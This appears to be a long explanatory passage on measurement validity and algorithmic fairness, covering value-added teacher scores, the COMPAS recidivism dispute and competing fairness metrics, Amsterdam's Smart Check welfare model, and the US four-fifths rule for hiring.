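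Jacobs and Wallach add that the other measure must already have passed its own validity tests, a condition that is hard to meet. Austin ISD's *Measurement Validity and Reliability of Professional Pathways for Teachers* compared the Texas school district's 2017–18 appraisal ratings with scores from EVAAS, a value-added model. The district's fuller report found "strong convergent validity" for the ratings. So Austin used EVAAS to check its appraisals, while researchers elsewhere use appraisals to check value-added models. If neither measure is well established, agreement between them is encouraging but can't show that either is right.

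Agreement between two measures proves even less when both use the same proxy. Jacobs and Wallach's example is COMPAS, a product that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. It counts someone as a reoffender if they are arrested again within two years. Its scores would probably agree with those of other products that use arrests, but the agreement would hide the fact that police arrest some innocent people and miss many crimes.

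Two risk scores can agree closely even if neither measures offending. Suppose 80% of the variation in each score comes from arrests and the other 20% is noise unique to that score. The two scores will then correlate at 0.80, regardless of what drives arrests. If half the variation in arrests comes from offending and half from where the police patrol, each score correlates with offending at √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63. If arrests depend only on patrols, the correlation with offending is zero, but the two scores still correlate at 0.80.

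For teachers, the shared proxy is the pupils' test. Papay (2011), one of the articles in the review, found that changing the test altered teachers' scores far more than changing the statistical model did. Two companies with different models could therefore produce similar scores just because they used the same test. In the district Papay studied, switching tests would have changed the average teacher's pay by $2,178 under a scheme that tied pay to teachers' scores. Backes and colleagues (2018) later found the scores less sensitive to a change of test, so the size of the problem may vary by place.

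People can also create false agreement between measures. A principal who has seen a teacher's value-added score before observing a lesson may rate the lesson accordingly. The two measures will then match more closely, but the closer match adds no new information about the teaching.

### Is the score picking up something else?

EVAAS gave consistently lower scores to teachers in schools with more pupils who were non-white, poorer, in special education or still learning English. The model may be partly measuring the pupils' circumstances, or more effective teachers may choose to work elsewhere. Jacobs and Wallach consider bias and inequality far more likely, but the correlation alone is not enough to establish which explanation is correct.

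The most direct evidence comes from experiments. Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger randomly assigned teachers to classes within schools in Los Angeles, so that no one could deliberately give a teacher easier pupils. The usual value-added scores predicted the results with little bias, and a larger project later found the same. These findings are good evidence for using the scores to compare teachers within a school, but they don't show whether comparisons between rich and poor schools are fair.

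Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height*, looked for an effect that teachers couldn't have. Using data on more than 360,000 New York pupils, they fitted common value-added models to the children's height. Among fourth-graders, having a teacher one standard deviation above average in "value-added" appeared to add 0.22 standard deviations to a child's height, or about 0.65 inches. The equivalent figures were 0.29 for maths and 0.26 for English.

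A teacher's apparent effect on height in one year was almost unrelated to the effect in the next, and schools had not sorted tall children into particular teachers' classes. The apparent effects seemed to come from one-year differences between classes, which the models counted as the teacher's effect. For instance, a gym teacher might measure one class while the students had their shoes on.

Value-added models often shrink a teacher's estimate towards the average to allow for noise. Two versions of the multiplier are:

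- without classroom shocks: *T* / (*T* + *P*/*n*)
- with classroom shocks: *T* / (*T* + *C* + *P*/*n*)

*T* is the variance of lasting differences between teachers, *C* the variance of one-year classroom shocks, *P* the variance among pupils and *n* the number of pupils. Suppose *T* is 0.04, *C* is 0.03, *P* is 0.5 and *n* is 25, and a class does 0.30 standard deviations better than expected. The second version multiplies 0.30 by *T*/(*T* + *C* + *P*/*n*), which is 0.04/0.09, so the estimated teacher effect is 0.13 standard deviations. The first version counts classroom shocks as lasting differences between teachers, so it uses 0.07 for *T* and multiplies 0.30 by 0.07/0.09, which raises the estimate to 0.23.

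When Bitler and colleagues used models that separated out the shocks, the effect on height fell to zero, as it should. They find this reassuring for research. But school districts rarely use such models, which need several years of data and can't detect a real improvement in a single year. A district that wants to reward this year's teaching can't simply switch to the better model, because that model measures a different construct.

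### A table that separates traits from methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to examine agreement and distinctness together. The evaluator measures at least two traits by at least two methods and correlates each set of scores with every other. In this example, the traits are skill at teaching maths and skill at teaching reading, the methods are value-added scores and lesson observation, and the correlations are invented.

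| | Maths, value-added | Reading, value-added | Maths, observation | Reading, observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, value-added | (0.60) | | | |
| Reading, value-added | 0.55 | (0.50) | | |
| Maths, observation | 0.25 | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Reading, observation | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.75 | (0.80) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, the correlation of each measure with a repeat of itself. The convergent evidence is the correlation between two methods of measuring the same skill, which is 0.25 for maths and 0.22 for reading. Campbell and Fiske wanted these correlations to be large enough to take seriously, and higher than the correlations between different skills measured by different methods. The latter are 0.20 and 0.18 here, so the convergent correlations are only slightly higher.

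They fail the next requirement because they do not exceed the correlations between different skills measured by the same method, which are 0.55 for value-added scores and 0.75 for observation. An observer's rating of a maths lesson predicts the same observer's rating of a reading lesson far better than it predicts the teacher's value-added score in maths, perhaps because observers who like a teacher rate everything highly.

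If the explanation were that good maths teachers are usually good reading teachers too, the two skills would also correlate strongly across methods, but those correlations are only 0.20 and 0.18. Noise is not the whole explanation either. With reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.80, even two measures of exactly the same skill would correlate at only √(0.60 × 0.80), or 0.69. Dividing 0.25 by 0.69 corrects for this and gives 0.36, which is still weak. With three or more traits, an evaluator can also check whether the traits relate to one another in the same pattern under every method.

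Like any test of agreement, the matrix works only if the methods are really different. Replacing the observers with a second value-added model that used the same tests would produce a much better-looking table.

### What the scores predict

Predictive validity is probably the strongest part of the case for value-added models. Using school and tax records, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014) found that pupils of teachers with high scores were more likely to attend college, earned more as adults and were less likely to become teenage parents, none of which goes into the scores. They estimated that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would raise a classroom's combined lifetime income by about $250,000. One critic in the review by Amrein-Beardsley and colleagues cites a reanalysis that found no economic benefit.

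A metric is also suspect if it predicts outcomes that the thing it measures could not have affected. Rothstein (2010) found that fifth-grade teachers' scores predicted their pupils' results in fourth grade, the year before they taught them. The teachers couldn't have caused those results, so the scores must partly reflect which pupils ended up in which class. Other economists have since argued that this test is not robust, and the Los Angeles experiment is evidence against a large bias of this kind within schools. Still, a district could easily run the same check on its own data.

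Hypothesis validity is similar, and Jacobs and Wallach admit that the line between the two is blurred. One natural hypothesis is that teachers whose lessons match the test's content get higher value-added scores. Polikoff and Porter (2014) expected correlations above 0.30 and found few, if any, that large. Either the measures of lesson content were poor or the value-added scores depended mostly on something other than what was taught, and the failed hypothesis doesn't show which.

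### Do consequences belong to validity?

Teachers whose jobs depend on test scores have reason to avoid the neediest pupils, teach only what the test covers or even cheat. These are the three most common worries about side effects in the review. In *Houston, We Have a Problem* (Collins, 2014), surveyed teachers under EVAAS described pressure, teaching to the test and scores that didn't match their principals' observations. Critics in the education magazine Kappan point out that between 2012 and 2015 Houston's results fell in several grades and subjects, compared with similar pupils elsewhere in Texas. This casts doubt on the promised improvement but doesn't show that EVAAS caused the fall, since a large city differs from the rest of its state in many other ways.

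When Messick included consequences in the concept of validity, he began the old dispute over whether any of this bears on the validity of the scores. *The Concept of Validity* (2004), by the psychologists Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, gives the clearest opposing view. For them, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They treat everything else, including usefulness, fairness and social effects, as a separate subject, though it may matter a great deal.

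Their definition is clear. If better teaching causes higher EVAAS scores, then EVAAS measures teaching to some extent, even if a district misuses the scores. The definition also favors experiments over collecting correlations. Its drawback for policy is that the attribute must exist. That is easy to grant for temperature, but it is harder to say what would make "fairness" or "teacher quality" a single real attribute that causes scores, especially when people disagree about what the words mean.

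Using a score can also change what causes it. The education researcher Lorrie Shepard gave the example of students who drop humanities courses in favour of science to raise their marks on the entrance test for American medical schools. The test may then become worse at finding people who will do well in medical school. Similarly, teaching to the test could make high EVAAS scores reflect practice on test questions more than good teaching. Borsboom and colleagues could accept this as evidence about validity too, because the causes of the scores have changed. Unlike Jacobs and Wallach, however, they would not call an accurate measure invalid because people use it harmfully.

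Michael Kane, a measurement theorist (not the economist of the Los Angeles experiment), offers a way around the argument over definitions. Kane's approach is to validate neither the test nor the score but a stated argument for using it, which he calls an *interpretation/use argument*. Whoever proposes the use writes down every claim it depends on, and each claim then needs its own evidence. A plan to dismiss the teachers with the lowest EVAAS scores would depend on at least five:

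1. The tests capture what pupils learned.
2. The model separates the teacher's share from everything else.
3. That share will be similar in later years.
4. Raising test scores is a good enough stand-in for effective teaching.
5. Replacing the lowest scorers does more good than harm.

The experiments support the second claim within schools, but the unstable scores weaken the third. On the fifth, Winters and colleagues found that pupils learned less with the teachers whom such policies would have removed, so dismissals might have helped. There was also some evidence that teachers with high scores were more likely to leave under these policies. A district deciding only whom to offer extra coaching would still need most of the claims but could tolerate more mistakes. A researcher comparing the averages of large groups of teachers would not need the fifth claim.

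In Kane's scheme, consequences therefore count when the argument is used to recommend a decision, and matter less when it is used only to describe something. Borsboom and colleagues would object that an argument can be persuasive even if the test measures nothing real. Kane answers that in most high-stakes testing "talk of Truth seems hollow", because institutions have to act on whatever evidence they have. The objection is still a good reason to let critics, and not only the people who wrote the argument, examine it.

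By this standard, the evidence for value-added models is mixed. Amrein-Beardsley and colleagues rated each article's evidence on using the models to evaluate teachers from 1 (against) to 5 (in favour). The average was 2.08, or 2.68 when they gave more weight to often-cited articles. They caution that they had not validated their rating scale, and that a general verdict on value-added models doesn't settle whether a particular district may use a particular model.

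SAS has advertised EVAAS as giving "precise, reliable and unbiased results" that go far beyond those of simpler models. *Methodological Concerns About the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS)* tested this claim using the scores of more than 1,700 Houston teachers and found that EVAAS was about as valid and reliable as other value-added models, and possibly more biased.

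## What do group fairness metrics measure?

Group fairness metrics compare some average of how a system treats different groups, such as men and women, and the system passes if the averages are equal (*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, 2025). The metrics differ in which average they use, so the same system can pass one and fail another.

Four metrics are especially common. In the formulas below, *D* = 1 means the system predicts an outcome for a person, and *Y* = 1 means the outcome happens. *S* is the score on which the prediction is based, and *a* and *b* are two groups. P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *a*) is the share of people who have the outcome among those in group *a* for whom the system predicted it.

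- *Demographic parity* (equal selection rates): P(*D* = 1 | *a*) = P(*D* = 1 | *b*)
- *Equalised odds* (equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates): P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *a*) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *b*) and P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *a*) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *b*)
- *Predictive parity* (equal precision): P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *a*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *b*)
- *Calibration* (equal outcomes at every score *s*): P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *a*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *b*)

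Demographic parity requires that a benefit or burden reach each group in proportion to its size. US employment regulators compare the same selection rates using the impact ratio, which divides one group's rate by another's. Demographic parity leaves out *Y*, so it doesn't measure whether the predictions are right. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) points out that even a perfect predictor violates it if the groups have different base rates. An employer could also satisfy it by choosing carefully from one group and at random from the other, which would be unfair to the qualified people who lost out. An appendix to *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) recommends demographic parity for decisions such as hiring and lending when past decisions were probably prejudiced.

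Equalised odds is meant to give people who would behave in the same way the same risk of a wrong prediction, whatever their group. A looser version, *equal opportunity*, requires only equal true positive rates.

Predictive parity and calibration both express the idea that a prediction should mean the same thing for everyone. Predictive parity applies this idea to yes-or-no predictions, and calibration applies it to each score. A system can satisfy one without the other. Suppose everyone a tool flags has a risk of either 60% or 90%, and the scores are accurate in both groups. If 30 of the 40 people flagged in group A have the higher score, 33 of the 40 will have the outcome. If only 10 of the 40 people flagged in group B have the higher score, 27 of the 40 will have the outcome. The scores are calibrated, but the tool lacks predictive parity because its precision is 82.5% in group A and 67.5%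 in group B.

*Individual fairness*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires a system to treat similar people similarly. It covers cases that group averages can hide. Suppose an employer selects 50% of white men and Black women but 30% of Black men and white women, and the four groups are the same size. The selection rate is then 40% for each race and each sex, so comparing rates by race or by sex alone shows no disparity. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) describes this weakness of broad categories.

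The difficulty with individual fairness is deciding who counts as similar. Dwork and colleagues suggested using the best approximation of similarity that society agrees on. Jacobs and Wallach reply that similarity is an essentially contested construct too, and that any practical measure of it will probably leave out something relevant.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these metrics concerns COMPAS, a product that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where judges used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores, which run from 1 to 10, with arrests over the next two years. It treats scores of 5 and above as predictions of reoffending.

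| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (share not flagged among those arrested again) | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

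ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who weren't arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as likely to reoffend. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were more likely not to have been flagged. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a flag meant about the same for both groups, since roughly six in ten flagged defendants in each group were arrested again. Other researchers found that the scores were calibrated by race.

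ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly, but they divided the same mistakes by different totals. COMPAS flagged 805 Black defendants who were not arrested again. ProPublica divided this number by all the Black defendants who were not arrested again and got 45%, compared with 23% for white defendants. Northpointe divided it by all the Black defendants who were flagged and got 37%, compared with 41% for white defendants. COMPAS therefore looks much harsher on Black defendants by ProPublica's calculation and slightly harsher on white defendants by Northpointe's. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* warns that this choice of denominator can drastically change how serious a harm appears.

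### Why the metrics conflict

A better version of COMPAS could not have fully satisfied both sides unless its predictions were perfect. For example, if a tool has 80% precision and an 80% true positive rate in each of two groups of 100 defendants, with base rates of 50% and 20%, its false positive rate is 20% in the first group and 5% in the second.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
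| Flagged, will reoffend (80% of the row above) | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged in total (so that 80% will reoffend) | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, will not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

Once the base rate, precision and true positive rate are fixed, only one false positive rate is possible. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

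false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. If two groups have different base rates but equal precision, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for calibrated scores at about the same time.

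In the example, equalizing the false positive rates would therefore mean either lower precision in group B or more missed reoffenders in group A. Flagging another 12 people in group B who will not reoffend would raise its false positive rate to 20%, but its precision would drop to 16/32, or 50%. Alternatively, the tool could keep 80% precision in group A and cut the false positive rate there to 5%, but it would catch only 10 of the 50 reoffenders. Chouldechova made a similar calculation for COMPAS. If precision were the same in both groups, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to that for white defendants would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend, up from 28%.

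Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be better to let precision differ between groups, for example by using different cut-offs. Even a small difference in precision allows a wide range of error rates. The result rules out exact equality on every metric, but a tool may still come reasonably close to equality on several.

### A dispute about values

Jacobs and Wallach treat the COMPAS dispute as an example of two metrics that correctly measure different ideas of fairness. Northpointe wanted a given score to imply the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants, while ProPublica wanted the two groups to have similar error rates. More data on defendants would not show which of these matters more.

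A judge who reads a score before deciding on bail has reason to want predictive parity. ProPublica replied to Northpointe that things look very different to defendants, especially those the software wrongly classifies as future criminals. Jacobs and Wallach object to conducting this argument in mathematics, because doing so hides the choice of values from the people most affected by that choice. They also doubt that either metric captures everything people mean by fairness. Both metrics measure only one system's outputs, for instance, and don't account for any earlier injustice.

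*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* notes that, in practice, the choice often falls to whoever designs the system. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners with experience across 23 countries. Some confused fairness with accuracy at first. Practitioners also reported difficulties including unclear definitions of fairness and limited support for metrics.

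Jacobs and Wallach are right about the central disagreement, but some of the dispute was about measurement. Critics said that ProPublica's cut-off was too low, though Chouldechova found that a higher one still left large differences in error rates. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly included too many reoffenders in its dataset. Correcting this lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction affects precision, which depends on the proportion of reoffenders, but hardly changes the false positive rate, which is calculated only among non-reoffenders, or the false negative rate, which is calculated only among reoffenders. It therefore matters more to Northpointe's evidence than to ProPublica's.

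### When the label is wrong

ProPublica and Northpointe both used arrests to decide who had reoffended. Suppose that groups A and B each have 100 people, 30 of whom will offend. Police will arrest 18 of the offenders in group A, 9 of those in group B, and no innocent people. An "arrest tool" flags exactly the people whom police will arrest, and an "offence tool" flags exactly the people who will offend.

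| | Arrest tool, group A | Arrest tool, group B | Offence tool, group A | Offence tool, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18% | 9% | 30% | 30% |
| *Judged by arrests* | | | | |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 15% | 23% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 60% | 30% |
| *Judged by offences* | | | | |
| True positive rate | 60% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
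| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The arrest tool looks perfect when checked against arrest records, even though it flags group A twice as often as group B for the same amount of crime. The offence tool predicts offences perfectly, but when checked against arrest records it appears to make many mistakes and to be biased against group B. An auditor who had only those records would wrongly choose the arrest tool.

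Demographic parity would show that the arrest tool flags one group twice as often, because selection rates don't depend on the label. But it couldn't show whether the difference came from offending or from policing. The selection rates would have been the same if group A really had 18 offenders and group B had 9.

Crime records have gaps large enough to matter for fairness tests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If the chance of being caught differs between groups, a fairness test may give misleading results. Mukundan and colleagues write that arrest records also reflect surveillance and recording practices.

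One partial remedy is to predict arrests for violent crime only. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) explains that police seem to arrest Black and white people at more similar rates for violent offences than for minor ones such as drug use. The label is therefore more trustworthy, but restricting it to violent crime changes the construct from reoffending in general to violent reoffending.

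### Can equal error rates do harm?

Corbett-Davies and Goel have a more basic objection to group fairness metrics. They argue that forcing a system to satisfy these metrics can harm the groups the metrics are meant to protect, and that error rates can differ between groups even when nobody has discriminated.

Suppose a tool correctly estimates that some defendants have a 60% chance of reoffending and the rest have a 10% chance. A court detains everyone whose estimated risk is above 50%, regardless of group.

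| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with 60% risk (detained) | 60 | 20 |
| Defendants with 10% risk (released) | 40 | 80 |
| Detained, would not have reoffended | 24 | 8 |
| Released, will not reoffend | 36 | 72 |
| False positive rate | 24/60 = 40% | 8/80 = 10% |

The court treats people with the same risk in the same way, yet the false positive rate is four times as high in group A because more of its members are high-risk. Statisticians call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. A biased decision-maker would apply a different cut-off to each group, but an error rate averages over everyone in a group, including people far from the cut-off.

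The court could equalise the rates by releasing 45 of the high-risk defendants in group A. About 27 of them would reoffend, and if their victims lived in the same community, group A would suffer much of the harm. Or the court could detain about 27 low-risk people in group B, about 24 of whom would not have reoffended. Corbett-Davies and Goel instead recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one cut-off to everybody.

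Accurate estimates may require information about protected traits. Women reoffend less than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex tends to overestimate women's risk. In ProPublica's data, 47.5% of the women whom COMPAS rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women.

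Calibration does not guarantee fairness either. Suppose a bank scores applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. In one largely minority neighbourhood, half of the residents have a 2% risk of default and half have a 30% risk. Everyone there gets a score of 16%, and 16% of them default, so the score is calibrated. If the bank lends only to people with scores below 10%, it rejects everyone in the neighbourhood, including the half with a 2% risk. This resembles *redlining*, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

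Another version of the objection concerns *levelling down*, which means making groups equal by making some people worse off without helping anyone else. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* cites work by Hu and Chen showing that enforcing equality can even leave every group worse off.

Defenders of error-rate metrics can answer that the errors do harm too. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which defendants whom a tool flags receive a longer sentence. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference between the groups is:

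extra sentence × (false positive rate of one group − false positive rate of the other)

If the extra sentence were 12 months, the COMPAS figures would give an average of 12 × (0.4485 − 0.2345), or about 2.6 months, more for Black defendants who didn't reoffend than for white ones. Criminal records explain only part of this gap. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge. This disagreement, too, is partly about values, because a supporter of the single cut-off would say that a court can't know in advance who won't reoffend and can only treat equal risks equally.

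The proposal also depends on good estimates of risk. In the invented court, the tool's estimates matched everyone's true risk, but a tool that learns from arrests may overstate the risk in a heavily policed group, and a single cut-off would then carry that error into the court's decisions. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this problem and say it has no easy solution when only arrests and convictions can be observed. Equalising error rates would not solve it either, because those rates are calculated from the same arrest and conviction data.

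They also accept exceptions to the single cut-off. A lender might set different standards for different groups to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, and a college might do so because a diverse student body benefits everyone. The consequences of a high score also matter. Some federal probation scores are meant to direct help to people at high risk, who may therefore benefit from being flagged.

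The objection is stronger against rules that require equal error rates than against using the rates as a warning. False positive rates of 40% for one group and 10% for another are a good reason to check the labels, the risk estimates and the cut-offs, though they don't prove that a court discriminates.

### Missing or guessed group membership

All of these metrics require knowing which group each person belongs to. ProPublica used the sheriff's office's record of each defendant's race, which may differ from what the defendant would have said. Jacobs and Wallach point out that race and gender are themselves contested constructs, whose meanings vary between cultures and over time, and they prefer to have people report their own race and gender. But many organisations don't have that information and may be tempted to infer it from other data.

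Random mistakes in the inference tend to hide differences. Suppose a company selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B, the groups are the same size, and software puts 20% of each in the wrong group. If the mistakes have nothing to do with selection, the measured rates will be:

- group A: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46%
- group B: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34%

The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12, and a bigger sample would not restore it.

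Mistakes related to selection can have the opposite effect. Suppose the software guesses people's groups from their addresses and puts 20 of the 100 members of group B in group A because they live in richer areas. The company selects 10 of those 20 and 20 of the remaining 80, so group B's measured rate is 25% instead of 30%. Group A's stays at 50%, so the gap appears to be 25 points instead of 20. An auditor who didn't know how the mistakes arose couldn't tell whether to adjust the figure up or down.

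Missing answers cause similar problems. If 40 members of group B decline to state their group and the company selects only 6 of them, the other 60 will have a selection rate of 24/60, or 40%, and the measured gap will be half the true gap.

Jacobs and Wallach think inferring race or gender is likely to cause harm even when people validate the inference carefully. Their warning is reasonable, since software that guesses people's race can be used for other purposes. But an organisation that neither asks for nor infers people's race or gender can't calculate fairness metrics for those groups, so any discrimination may go unnoticed.

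### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam had better data than most and tried hard to build a fair system. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, and more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find a problem in a larger share of cases and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

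Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the technical findings, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project more broadly. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals.

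Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any previous benefits, but not their sex, nationality or age. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations. City staff had labelled which of these were "investigation worthy", and the city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Lighthouse's figures for the first version show how much the verdict on fairness depends on the metric.

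| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation (the false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. It chose the measure in the third row, which Lighthouse calls the *false positive share*, and rejected the one in the second row as too narrowly focused on efficiency.

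The false positive share fits the goal if the burden falls on the group as a whole. It fits less well if the goal is to protect innocent individuals, because it equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group that needs no investigation. The table implies that this proportion was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. Even if the city had cut the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.7%, non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged (13.7 ÷ 0.403), compared with 26% for Dutch applicants.

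The first model was biased by the city's measure. It was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases they did the reverse. This almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the chosen measure. But the share of flags that were wrong then differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and false positive rates differed more between full-time parents and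 others. Lighthouse slightly overstates the trade-off between metrics by calling it mathematically guaranteed. The mathematics guarantees only that some gap will remain, and a more accurate model can sometimes narrow several gaps at once.

An advisory council that included benefit recipients had opposed the project from the start. It persuaded the city to use fewer variables, but in March 2022 it called for the experiment to end, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that reweighting by nationality might leave women with a migration background worse off. Nationality is also an imperfect proxy for migration background, because the child of migrants may hold only a Dutch passport.

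In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the Smart Check model, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

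Lighthouse can explain only part of this. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries, so the model probably flagged too many people. A higher cut-off could have fixed that, but it's less clear why the bias reversed. Some of the reversal may have been chance. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women (invented numbers), chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

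Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city couldn't "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. The team wanted about another year to improve it, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later explained that a model with so much bias would have been very hard to justify. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry on Smart Check, lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally than the existing process does on almost all sensitive characteristics.

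Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose decisions the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias in the human process but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

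## Does the four-fifths ratio measure unlawful discrimination?

Employers in the United States have had an official fairness metric since 1978, when four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines explain how the agencies will judge hiring tests and other ways of choosing staff. Under their *four-fifths rule*, the agencies compare each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often. If the first rate is below 80% of the second, they generally treat the gap as evidence of *adverse impact*, a substantial difference in selection rates that disadvantages the group. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the women's impact ratio is 35/50, or 0.70, which is below the 0.80 threshold.

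The four-fifths rule amounts to demographic parity with some tolerance. Developers have built it into fairness software, and New York City makes employers publish impact ratios for automated hiring tools. But the agencies that wrote the rule said in questions and answers issued in 1979 that it is a rule of thumb and doesn't settle whether an employer has broken the law.

### What the law asks

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the ban covers some neutral practices as well as deliberate discrimination. Duke Power had required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants. Lawyers call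 liability for such practices *disparate impact*.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that attacks the Guidelines, sets out the three steps of a claim:

1. The person complaining shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
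3. If the employer succeeds, the person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The ratio is relevant only to the first step, and it isn't enough to establish even that, because a gap in selection rates doesn't show what caused it. Suppose a warehouse tests whether applicants can lift 25 kilograms, and 90% of men and 60% of women pass. The ratio is 0.67, but the test is lawful if the job is lifting 25-kilogram boxes and no equally effective alternative exists. An employer who rejects one woman because she is a woman breaks the law even if the firm's ratio is 1.

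In the second step under the Guidelines, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact has to show that the procedure is valid. The employer can use three kinds of evidence. *Criterion-related* evidence shows that scores predict important elements of work behaviour, and *content* evidence shows that the test is representative of important aspects of the job. *Construct* evidence shows that the test measures characteristics that matter for success in the job. For example, a firm that uses software to score applicants' conscientiousness could offer data showing that the software measures conscientiousness and that conscientious people do better in that job. It would be hard to show that the personality products Rhea and colleagues audited measure the intended traits, because their scores were so unstable.

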